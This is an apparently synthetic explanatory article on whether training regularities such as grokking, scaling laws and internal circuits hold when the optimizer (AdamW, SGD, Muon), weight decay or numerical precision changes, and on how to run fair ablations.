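# Do regularities in neural network training survive changes to the standard recipe?

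## What is the standard recipe, and what counts as surviving a change to it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on a body of data. Researchers have recorded patterns that recur across training runs. Some abilities appear abruptly, some appear in a stable order, and the final error falls along a smooth curve as networks and datasets grow. Theories of how networks learn draw on these regularities, and several arguments in AI safety depend on them holding for future systems.

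Most of the evidence comes from networks trained in much the same way. A pattern seen only in those networks could be a property of neural networks in general, or it could come from one ingredient of the training method, such as the rule that updates the weights. To find out which, researchers run ablations, in which they change or remove one ingredient, hold the rest fixed, and see what happens to the pattern.

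### The components of the recipe

The standard recipe starts with a transformer, which takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, in which every position takes information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The language models in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), for example, have 20 layers.

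The network learns to predict the next token. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. The text comes mostly from the web. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) drew on a typical mixture of 3.8 trillion tokens of filtered web text, 250 billion tokens of code and 55 billion tokens of mathematics.

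The remaining ingredients govern how the weights change. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes the following settings as standard. The optimizer is AdamW, with a default weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights towards zero) of 0.1. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, rises during the first 1% of training and then falls to zero along a cosine curve.

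Other teams vary the learning rate schedule. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small language model whose learning rate rose for 100 steps, stayed constant until the final stage, and then fell to 1% of its peak. The team also raised the share of curated text in that final stage, so a pattern that appeared then could come from either change.

The choice of optimizer is no longer settled. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) reviews open mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Developers who have released frontier models of this kind since 2025 and disclosed their recipes used Muon, a newer optimizer, for most of the weights. The examples are GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each trained on between 15.5 and 32 trillion tokens. A regularity that depends on AdamW may therefore already be missing from some very large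 models.

### Three rules for updating the weights

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest optimizer. On each step it takes a random batch of data and computes the gradient G, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weight matrix W a little way in the opposite direction, where η is the learning rate:

W ← W − ηG

AdamW treats each weight separately. For a single weight w with gradient g, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square:

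m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm/(√v + ε) − ηλw

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages, and ε prevents division by zero. Implementations also correct both averages for starting at zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps roughly similar in size for weights with large and small gradients. The last term is the weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ of its value on every step, whatever the gradient.

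Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats a weight matrix as a whole. It accumulates gradients in a momentum matrix M, with a constant μ that sets how quickly old ones fade, and then transforms M before using it:

M ← μM + G

O = UVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηO

The product UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of M. It splits the action of M into a rotation or reflection (Vᵀ), a stretch along each axis (Σ), and a second rotation or reflection (U). The amounts of stretch are the singular values. Muon orthogonalizes M by dropping Σ, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1.

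For example, a momentum matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 9 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 1. A step proportional to this matrix, as in SGD, changes the weights nine times as much along the first direction as along the second. Orthogonalization turns the matrix into one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose singular values are both 1, so the weights change equally along both directions. If the same matrix is AdamW's first gradient, dividing by √v reduces every entry to its sign, which gives rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). The singular values are then 2 and 0, so the weights change only along the first direction.

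An exact decomposition is slow to compute, so implementations approximate it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, describes a procedure that divides M by its overall size and then repeatedly applies a polynomial that sends each singular value σ to aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. With DeepSeek's first set of constants (a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750, c = 2.0315), the example's rescaled singular values of 0.99 and 0.11 become 1.11 and 1.05 after two rounds. DeepSeek runs eight such rounds, then two more with different constants that settle the values at 1. It keeps AdamW for the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the output layer and the normalization weights, so its models are trained with both optimizers, as in nearly all "Muon runs".

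Researchers disagree about why Muon works. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that random or even inverted singular values work just as well. If so, a difference between Muon-trained and AdamW-trained networks need not come from equalizing directions, even though that is the most visible difference between the two rules.

### The patterns at issue

In grokking, a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones for a long time before it begins to get them right. An induction head is an attention unit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. In transformers trained on text, these heads tend to form within a short stretch of training. Order of learning is the tendency of networks to learn simple structure before complex structure, and of separate runs to acquire skills in a similar sequence.

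A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the size of the network, the amount of data or the amount of computation. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, write it as:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss of the trained model, N its number of parameters (weights), and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The first term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the second is the loss added by having finite data. The exponents α and β determine how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow, while the coefficients A and B set their scale. If α were 0.3, a tenfold larger network would halve the first term. Doubling A would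 double that term at every network size, but a tenfold larger network would still halve it. As Volkova and colleagues point out, almost all studies of such laws hold the optimizer fixed, usually at AdamW.

### The case that regularities can ground a theory

The most ambitious claim about these patterns comes from Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The fourteen authors argue that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, a mathematical theory that would stand to neural networks roughly as classical mechanics stands to moving bodies. It would predict coarse, aggregate quantities and leave individual weights alone. They point to five bodies of work:

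- simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly;
- limits, such as infinite width, in which the behavior becomes simpler;
- empirical laws, including scaling laws;
- theories that separate the effects of settings such as the learning rate from the rest of training;
- phenomena that recur across architectures, datasets and tasks.

The last item is the most relevant to ablations. Simon and colleagues reason that when many different systems behave alike, the behavior should depend on what they share, and a simple explanation may exist. They cite image generators with different architectures that turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. They also cite evidence that networks with different starting weights, widths and architectures form similar internal representations, and that the similarity increases with size and performance.

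The inference is reasonable, but it does not explain why the architectures agree. Two architectures may agree because learning works that way, because natural data has a certain structure, or because the experimenters used the same optimizer for both. Simon and colleagues lean towards structure in data as the source of shared representations, but allow that scaling exponents may also depend on architecture and optimizer. Their ten open directions include the question of in what sense large models trained differently learn similar representations. There is no single measure of similarity, and they cite work from 2026 in which the apparent convergence depended crucially on the measure chosen. No one knows the full range of training conditions under which the convergence holds.

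Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, expect the opposite. A network's loss has many low points, and optimizers that take different paths can end in different ones. Pascanu and colleagues think the field has judged optimizers too much by speed and too little by the kind of solution each one reaches. This view is partly compatible with the program of Simon and colleagues, because two optimizers could give loss curves with the same exponent and still leave different computations inside the network. Whether a regularity survives a change of optimizer would then depend on whether it concerns the loss curve or the internal computations.

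### Five things that can survive separately

A change to the recipe can affect a regularity in at least five respects.

1. Occurrence: whether the pattern appears at all. Wen and colleagues found that the overall size of the gradient increased as the learning rate fell under every optimizer they tracked. Its absolute size differed from one optimizer to another.
2. Timing: when the pattern appears, in steps, tokens or computation. A network might still grok under a new optimizer, but in a tenth of the steps.
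3. Order: which of several things comes first. Every skill could arrive earlier under a faster optimizer while the sequence stayed the same, or two skills could change places while the total training time stayed the same.
4. Mechanism: which internal computation produces the behavior. Two networks can solve the same arithmetic problems with different circuits, and a test of their answers alone would not reveal it.
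5. Exponent: for a scaling law, how fast the loss falls with scale. A power law can persist with a new exponent, or keep its exponent while the coefficient moves.

A pattern can pass on some of these counts and fail on others, and one that seems to fail may only need restating. This is partly why the usual question, whether a pattern is an artifact of the recipe or a deep fact about learning, is too coarse. Simon and colleagues describe an example of a pattern that needs restating. The sharpness of a network measures how strongly the loss surface curves at the current weights. When experimenters train a typical network by gradient descent on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rises and then levels off near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The plateau is about 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and about 100 at 0.02. Restating "sharpness levels off at 200" as "sharpness levels off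 near 2/η" gives a law that still holds when the learning rate changes.

A restated law can also have a different exponent. With SGD, doubling both the batch size (the amount of data per step) and the learning rate barely changes the course of training over the same total amount of data. For adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, Malladi and colleagues argued in 2022 that the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size. The two settings are still related, but a researcher who applied the SGD rule to AdamW would get the wrong learning rate.

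Restatement has a cost, since a law with enough free factors will fit anything. Volkova and colleagues handle this well. They keep A, B, E and both exponents at the values fitted for AdamW, and give every other optimizer just two numbers:

L = A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β + E

An optimizer with ρ_D = 1.5 behaves as if it had 50% more data. A separate fit for each optimizer has five free parameters instead of two and reportedly extrapolates much worse. A restated law should count as surviving the change if it has fewer free parameters than a fresh fit and still predicts runs that weren't used in the fitting.

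### What a fair ablation needs

These distinctions don't help if the comparison is poor, and the most common fault is unequal tuning. Wen and colleagues started with the AdamW settings that OpenAI published for GPT-3, a widely copied baseline. Changing only the learning rate let a 100-million-parameter model reach the same loss up to twice as fast. Papers had reported that several new optimizers were twice as fast as AdamW, in some cases compared with that baseline. When Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately, the largest speedup over AdamW was 1.4-fold, and at 1.2 billion parameters it was about 1.1-fold.

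Comparing optimizers at identical settings can still be unfair, because the best settings differ between them. In the same benchmark, the best weight decay was about 0.1 for the AdamW optimizer, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine things to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, including warmup length and numerical precision, and calls for comparable tuning budgets on both sides.

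A fair ablation should also change one factor at a time, which is difficult. In the update rules above, weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ per step, so doubling the learning rate also doubles the effective weight decay unless the experimenter halves λ. The same λ can also impose different constraints under different optimizers. Apte proves, for an idealized form of Muon on a simple quadratic loss, that constant weight decay eventually keeps every singular value of the weight matrix at or below 1/λ, however large the gradients are. SGD has no such fixed limit. On a comparable problem, its weight decay pulls the weights a fixed proportion of the way towards zero.

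Tuning each optimizer separately therefore conflicts to some degree with changing one factor at a time, because the best settings for two optimizers will differ in several ways. The right comparison depends on the question. Comparing each optimizer at its own best settings shows what happens when a laboratory switches from one to the other. Identifying which ingredient causes a pattern also requires a comparison at matched settings and a report of what else changed.

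Even two careful studies can differ in a factor that neither was designed to test. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), by Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, ranked two relatives of AdamW above Muon, while Wen and colleagues ranked Muon higher. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. They used at least 400,000 tokens per step, while the most heavily tuned runs in the other benchmark used at most 100,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favors methods that average out the noise.

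The experimenter also has to specify the metric and when to measure it. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate fell, so a ranking taken halfway through training can be the reverse of the final one. Claims about timing also need a unit, because a pattern can appear after fewer steps but more tokens if the batch size has changed.

Each recipe also needs to be run with several random seeds. The seed sets the starting weights and usually the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seed will end with different weights. In their tuning sweeps, Wen and colleagues accepted a new setting when it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. A difference that small between two recipes means little unless we know how much the loss varies between seeds of the same recipe. Similarly, if the onset of a pattern varies widely between seeds, one run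 per recipe cannot show that the recipe changed the onset.

Finally, a result may hold only at the scale of the experiment. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on models of 30 to 600 million parameters, trained on 5 to 2,560 tokens per parameter, and tunes the learning rate separately for each combination of model size, data budget and optimizer. Which optimizer gave the better starting point for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) depended on the amount of pretraining data, so even well-tuned comparisons could reach opposite conclusions at different data budgets.

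## Does grokking depend on weight decay, optimizer and precision?

Networks have grokked under SGD, AdamW and Muon, in transformers and in simpler architectures, and sometimes without weight decay. But the delay before they generalize varies enormously between settings, and a badly chosen setting can prevent grokking. Some published conclusions about what grokking requires come from experiments that ran one optimizer at settings suited to another.

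### The original finding

Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022 in *Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets*. They trained small transformers on arithmetic tables, such as modular addition. In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b, both smaller than a fixed number p, and has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 97, the answer for 60 and 50 is 13. The full table has 97² = 9,409 entries. They trained the network repeatedly on some entries and tested it on the rest. In one run on modular division, the network fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the others.

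Manir and Rupa give a milder example in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026). They trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of feed-forward layers without attention, on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97. The MLP answered every training pair correctly by step 1,000 and reached 99% accuracy on the test pairs at step 33,000, a grokking delay of 32,000 steps.

During the delay the training loss is close to zero, so the gradient is tiny. An explanation of grokking has to identify what keeps moving the weights and why they move towards a solution that generalizes.

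### Weight norm, circuit efficiency and feature learning

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) proposes that networks generalize when their weight norm, the overall size of the weights, lies in a certain range. On this account, a network that starts with large weights first fits the training data while its norm is outside that range. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until their norm enters it.

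Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned this account into a formula. Let V be the sum of the squared weights. If V shrinks by a fraction γ on every step, it decays exponentially. The time it takes to fall from V_mem, its value at memorization, to V_post, its value after grokking, is then about

delay ≈ (1/γ) · ln(V_mem/V_post)

With AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0, the formula gave a mean delay of 1,251 steps over ten seeds, and the measured mean was 1,000. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 brought grokking forward from step 12,700 to step 2,100. The formula uses V_post, which is known only after grokking. A version that forecasts the delay when the network memorizes the training data had a mean error of 35%.

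Truong and colleagues measured γ at about 0.0014. They conclude that AdamW accelerates the shrinkage, because the learning rate times the weight decay is only 0.001. But that product is the rate at which weight decay shrinks the weights, and γ is the rate for their squares. Weight decay alone would shrink the squares at about 0.002 per step, so the gradient seems to have slowed the decline.

Varma and colleagues proposed a related account in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023). They suppose that a network contains two competing circuits, one that stores the training answers and one that computes the general rule, for example by combining sine and cosine waves to do modular addition. The memorizing circuit forms quickly. The general circuit forms slowly but is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually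 favors it. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights for every extra example, while the general circuit does not. They therefore predicted that a network that had grokked would return to memorizing if trained further on a small enough dataset. They observed this and called it ungrokking.

Kumar and colleagues, in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), attribute the delay to features. In lazy training the weights w move so little from their starting values w₀ that the network's output f is almost linear in the change:

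f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + ∇f(x, w₀) · (w − w₀)

The network then fits the training data by recombining its initial features, which may not suit the task. It generalizes later, when the weights have moved far enough to change those features. Kumar and colleagues produced grokking this way in shallow networks trained with squared-error loss and no weight decay.

The accounts overlap, since shrinking the weights can also favor an efficient circuit. They differ most on what should happen without weight decay, which ends memorization in the first two accounts but is not needed in Kumar and colleagues' account. Their result did not explain why deeper networks trained with cross-entropy (the loss that language models use) often seemed to need weight decay.

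### Rounding errors can stop grokking

Power and colleagues had already seen networks generalize without weight decay when the training set was large enough. With smaller sets, they usually memorized the training data and improved no further. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) attribute this failure to the arithmetic used to compute the loss.

The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Let z be the logit of the correct answer. Its margin m over the other answers, its probability q and the gradient g on its logit are

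m = z − ln(sum of e^(logit) over the wrong answers)

q = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

g = q − 1

As the margin m grows, e^(−m) shrinks. A 32-bit number near 1 has only about seven decimal digits, so once m passes 16.6, the computer rounds 1 + e^(−m) to exactly 1. The loss and the gradient on the correct answer then become exactly zero, although their true values are small but nonzero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

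The margin gets that large because, once every training answer is right, multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorization the gradient points largely in the direction of this scaling. The logits grow, mostly because the weights do, until the rounding error stops learning.

Prieto and colleagues trained MLPs on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and counted the training examples in softmax collapse. Test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse set in, which happened later with 64-bit arithmetic than with 32-bit. They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits, a variant called StableMax. With this change, MLPs trained on 40% of the addition table grokked without weight decay, whereas their test accuracy had stayed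 at chance with the ordinary softmax. They also built an optimizer that removes the part of the gradient that only rescales the logits. Networks trained with it generalized quickly, without the long initial period of memorization.

The weights grew substantially while the StableMax networks grokked, so grokking does not require a falling weight norm. This limits a proposal by Manir and Rupa, who suggest that networks of a given width grok when their weight norm reaches a characteristic value. In their five networks of width 512, the root-mean-square weight at grokking lay between 0.016 and 0.025. But they trained all five with weight decay, which pushes the norm down whether or not the fall causes generalization, and they ran only one seed of each.

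StableMax changes the shape of the loss as well as its rounding errors, so it alters two factors at once. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, provide a cleaner ablation. They kept the ordinary loss and computed the gradient as

g = −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))

This equals q − 1 algebraically, but it avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers. Without weight decay, a two-layer MLP learning a² + b² modulo 97 reached 61% test accuracy under the standard arithmetic. Around step 1,250 its margin hit the rounding limit, and accuracy fell to 23%. With the corrected gradient, accuracy kept rising, to 85%. In a separate experiment with a weight decay of 0.2, two-layer MLPs reached 100% on the same task. Rounding explains much of the failure without weight decay, but weight decay still appears to help once the rounding error is corrected.

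Precision has a smaller effect when weight decay is present. Barron and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1.0. Mean test accuracy was 94% with standard 32-bit arithmetic and 100% with either the corrected gradient or standard 64-bit arithmetic.

Whether such a run reaches the rounding limit depends on the constant ε in AdamW's update. Late in training the gradient g is much smaller than ε, so AdamW's step is roughly proportional to g/ε. This step balances the weight decay when g is about the size of ε. Since g shrinks like e^(−m), where m is the margin, the margin settles near ln(1/ε). The default ε of 10⁻⁸ gives a margin of 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit of 16.6, while 10⁻⁷ gives 16.1, just below it. Two laboratories could therefore get different grokking curves because of a difference in ε that neither reported.

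The rounding error also accounts for a pattern that Thilak and colleagues linked to grokking in 2022. They saw the loss of Adam-trained networks spike repeatedly after memorization, with test accuracy jumping at the same time, and called this the slingshot mechanism. According to Barron and colleagues, AdamW's running average of squared gradients decays while the gradients round to zero. When a few examples drop back below the limit, their gradients return, and AdamW divides them by a very small number and takes a huge step. The corrected gradient removed the spikes, and networks trained on addition modulo 31 then grokked faster in all five seeds. Slingshots therefore depend on the numerical format and the optimizer, but grokking does not require them.

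### What Manir and Rupa's comparison supports

To separate the effect of architecture from that of tuning, Manir and Rupa compared a one-layer transformer with a four-layer MLP, both of width 512, on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. In an early comparison the transformer's grokking delay was 2.18 times as long as the MLP's, but the transformer had a poorly chosen learning rate and weight decay. After retuning, the mean delays over five seeds were 50,800 steps for the transformer and 45,600 for the MLP, a ratio of 1.11. They conclude that earlier reports of a gap between architectures mostly reflect differences in optimizer and regularization.

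Later in their paper, they found the best weight decay for each architecture and reran the comparison with five seeds, which raised the ratio from 1.11 to 1.90. They describe this as the definitive comparison. The ratio rose because the MLP's delay fell to 26,800 steps. They attribute the change to raising the transformer's weight decay from 1.0 to 5.0, but the transformer's mean delay was 50,800 steps at both values. The transformer's delays also had a standard deviation of 38,700 steps, so five seeds are too few to tell whether the gap between the architectures is real.

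A more basic problem with both ratios is that Manir and Rupa trained every transformer with AdamW and every MLP with SGD plus momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps. Their results show that two combinations of architecture and optimizer can have similar delays, but not how much the architecture or the optimizer contributes. They acknowledge that separating the two remains an open challenge.

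Their second main conclusion is that grokking occurs only in a narrow band of weight decay. For the MLP under SGD, all three seeds grokked at values from 0.0001 to 0.001. At 0.002, twice the best value, no network could fit the training data. The upper limit is sharp, but the working range still spans a factor of ten. For the transformer under AdamW, all three seeds grokked at every value from 0.1 to 5.0, the largest they tried, so the working range spans at least a factor of fifty.

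The range of weight decays that produces grokking also varies between experiments. Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with AdamW at the same learning rate as Manir and Rupa, 0.001. All ten seeds grokked at weight decays from 0.1 to 1.0, but only three did at 2.0 and none at 5.0, the value that had worked best for Manir and Rupa. The two teams used different widths and batch sizes and trained on different shares of the table, and any of these differences could have shifted the upper limit. At the lower end, failure depends partly on how long the runs last. Truong and colleagues stopped their runs at a weight decay of 0.01 after 15,000 steps, while Manir and Rupa stopped theirs after 400,000.

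Manir and Rupa also report that greater depth requires a more stable architecture. Four of five MLPs grokked with two layers, none with four, and three of five with eight, but the eight-layer networks were twice as wide and had residual connections (paths that carry a layer's input past it unchanged) and normalization. However, the plain four-layer design grokked in all five seeds elsewhere in the paper, in runs with double the width (512), triple the learning rate (0.03) and a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.002.

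The weight decay sweep suggests that the change in weight decay mattered, because a value of 0.002 again prevented every four-layer network from fitting the training data, even at the larger width and learning rate. Two-layer networks did fit the data at that value, so deeper networks may tolerate less weight decay, but plain four-layer networks can still grok.

### SGD at AdamW's settings and at its own

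Truong and colleagues trained networks on half of the addition table modulo 97 with SGD and with AdamW, using a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0 for both. AdamW grokked in all five seeds and SGD in none. They infer that grokking needs an optimizer that, like AdamW, can keep memorization separate from the shrinking of the weights. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports the same contrast in three seeds at the same learning rate and weight decay. SGD's training accuracy never exceeded 1.9%, when chance is 1.0%. The paper warns that this tested only one configuration, without momentum or warmup.

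In both experiments SGD never learned the training examples, so neither shows whether it would generalize after memorizing them. The reason is its update rule, which changes a weight w by −η(g + λw), where g is now the gradient for that weight. With λ = 1, the decay term is larger than the gradient unless the gradient is at least as large as the weight. AdamW's early steps are close to η even when the gradient is small, so its weights can grow despite the decay.

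In *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, Shirodkar (2026) trained a one-block transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately for SGD, AdamW and Muon. The table below lists the fastest setting for each optimizer alongside the matched comparison by Truong and colleagues.

| Experiment | Optimizer | Learning rate | Weight decay | Shrinkage per step | Result |
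|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | SGD | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.001 | none of 5 seeds grokked |
| Truong and colleagues | AdamW | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 5 of 5, mean step 1,760 |
| Shirodkar | SGD | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.00075 | 3 of 3, median step 800 |
| Shirodkar | AdamW | 0.003 | 2.0 | 0.006 | 2 of 3, median step 650 |
| Shirodkar | Muon | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.016 | median step 875 |

With SGD, the weights shrink by almost the same proportion per step in the two experiments, but the learning rate is 300 times larger in Shirodkar's, so each unit of gradient moves the weights 300 times as far. SGD can grok with that much shrinkage if the gradient moves the weights enough. At a weight decay of 0.001, it also grokked in all three seeds, taking a median of 1,000 steps at the highest learning rate.

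The two studies' step counts are not comparable, because their tasks and thresholds differ. Shirodkar counts a network as having grokked at 90% test accuracy, and Truong and colleagues at 99%. SGD's accuracy hovered around 90% at high learning rates, so some of its fastest runs might fall short of 99%. But SGD can pass 99% on modular addition, as it did in all five seeds with Manir and Rupa's MLPs.

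The matched comparison is misleading as evidence about SGD in general, because a weight decay of 1.0 is ordinary for AdamW in this task but 400 times the best value Shirodkar found for SGD.

### Muon's speedup and the later collapse

The same concern applies to *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025), the first report of that effect. Tveit and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on modular arithmetic, greatest common divisors and the parity of binary numbers. Networks grokked at a mean epoch (full pass over the training data) of 153 with AdamW and 103 with Muon, averaged across all the tasks and three versions of the softmax. The two optimizers used the same strength of weight decay, but the paper reports no learning rates and no separate tuning, so the comparison may have favored either one.

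Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, ran sweeps for Muon and AdamW on addition modulo 113. At the settings they chose, the median network grokked at step 5,400 with Muon and at step 8,300 with AdamW, a ratio of 1.54. They chose the fastest AdamW setting that stayed stable after grokking, but no Muon setting stayed stable, so they chose the Muon setting on speed alone. The fastest AdamW run in the sweep grokked at step 6,300, which reduces the ratio to 1.17. In Shirodkar's comparison, AdamW was faster than Muon at its best setting, though one of its three seeds did not grok.

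The evidence that Muon makes grokking more reliable is stronger than the evidence that it makes grokking faster. Janati and colleagues' models grokked at all nine Muon settings and at seven of eleven AdamW settings. At the selected settings, the five Muon seeds grokked within 100 steps of one another, while the AdamW seeds were spread over 7,700 steps. But in Shirodkar's 24-layer transformers, none of the eleven 6,000-step runs with plain Muon reached 90% accuracy.

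Janati and colleagues kept training networks after they had grokked and found that test accuracy was unstable. It later fell below 95% at all nine Muon settings, in the worst case to 0.78%, roughly the level of guessing. In one closely monitored run, it dropped from 100% to 19% within ten steps and was back at 99.9% about 300 steps later. An experimenter who stopped at the first success, or measured accuracy only at the end, could miss such a collapse.

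Four of the seven AdamW settings that grokked also collapsed, so this problem is not unique to Muon. The damage increased with the learning rate under AdamW, but under Muon it showed no consistent relation to the hidden layers' learning rate or weight decay.

To find what had failed, Janati and colleagues saved five Muon-trained networks immediately before and after a collapse and swapped parts between the two versions. The output layer from before the collapse still worked on the later internal features, but the later output layer failed even on the earlier features. A single update to the output layer, which AdamW trains even in a Muon run, had therefore caused each collapse. When they fitted fresh output layers to collapsed networks using only the training examples, test accuracy returned to at least 98.2%, so the internal features still contained the information needed to answer.

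Rounding errors also contributed here. Janati and colleagues switched five runs to an accurate cross-entropy calculation at step 6,000, and none had collapsed by step 100,000. With the standard calculation, all five collapsed, even when Muon's learning rate was cut tenfold. Correcting the gradient only at the update where each network collapsed did not prevent the collapse, so the problem must have built up earlier. They have not established exactly how.

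Accurate arithmetic did not prevent collapse in every architecture. Those five networks had no normalization layers. When Janati and colleagues added RMS normalization, which rescales the internal features to a standard size, all four new runs collapsed even though the loss was computed accurately. This time, updates to the embeddings caused the collapse. Nearly all modern language models include some form of normalization, so the collapse that precision cannot explain happened in the setup closer to the standard recipe.

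### Does grokking occur in ordinary training?

All these arithmetic networks trained on a small dataset many times, until they had memorized it. Even in this setting, a modest change can remove the delay. Prieto and colleagues usually gave each number its own input unit. When they gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead, training and test accuracy on modular addition rose together. Larger training sets also remove the delay. Language models, by contrast, train on huge datasets and go through most of the text only once or a few times.

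In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) see little evidence that grokking and several other well-known puzzles appear in real applications. They argue that researchers should use such phenomena to test broad theories of deep learning rather than explain each one separately.

Two studies report behavior like grokking in language model pretraining. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv et al., 2024) found that the training loss fell quickly, while the ability to copy text from earlier in the context lagged behind and then rose abruptly. In *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), Li, Fan and Zhou examined checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained in roughly one pass over its data. They found that scores on related benchmarks kept improving after the loss on groups of training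 examples had stopped falling, and that different kinds of data reached this stage at different times. Meanwhile, the routes that examples took through the model's experts became more alike, which they interpret as a shift from memorization to shared structure.

Both studies describe abilities that appear late in realistic training, but they use a looser definition of grokking. In the arithmetic experiments the dataset is fixed, so new data can't explain the late improvement. OLMoE kept training on new text after its loss on earlier examples had leveled off, and the benchmark gains could have come from that text. In the copying result, a skill appears late, but there is no memorized training set for it to generalize from.

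The rounding account is also unlikely to apply to ordinary pretraining. A margin of 16.6 means the model gives the correct token a probability within about one ten-millionth of 1, and most text is too unpredictable for such high confidence. Barron and colleagues note that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

A closer analogue of the arithmetic experiments is a language model trained repeatedly on a small body of text until it has memorized much of it. Shirodkar trained a 75-million-parameter transformer this way, with about 24 passes over 10 million tokens of web text. Under AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1, the model learned to predict 70% of the training tokens correctly. Its loss on new text rose and did not later recover within the 15,000 steps of the run.

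## Do different optimizers reach the same internal solution?

Networks trained with AdamW and with Muon can reach nearly the same loss with measurably different weights and internal features. Researchers have found this difference in small networks trained on arithmetic, language models and image classifiers. It is less certain that the networks also compute their answers differently, because most of the measurements are of how evenly the weights or features use the available directions, and two networks can differ in this while doing the same computation.

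### The Fourier circuit for modular addition

Arithmetic networks are the easiest place to look for a change of mechanism, because researchers know in detail how some of them work. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with AdamW on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 and worked out its algorithm from the weights. The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. It then combines the two inputs according to the identities

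cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer gets the highest possible score, 1, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

On a clock face, p is 12 and k is 1, so each hour is 30°. To add 10 and 3, the network turns 10 into the point (0.5, −0.87) and 3 into (0, 1). The identities combine these into (0.87, 0.5), the point for 1. The correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1, its neighbor 2 gets 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

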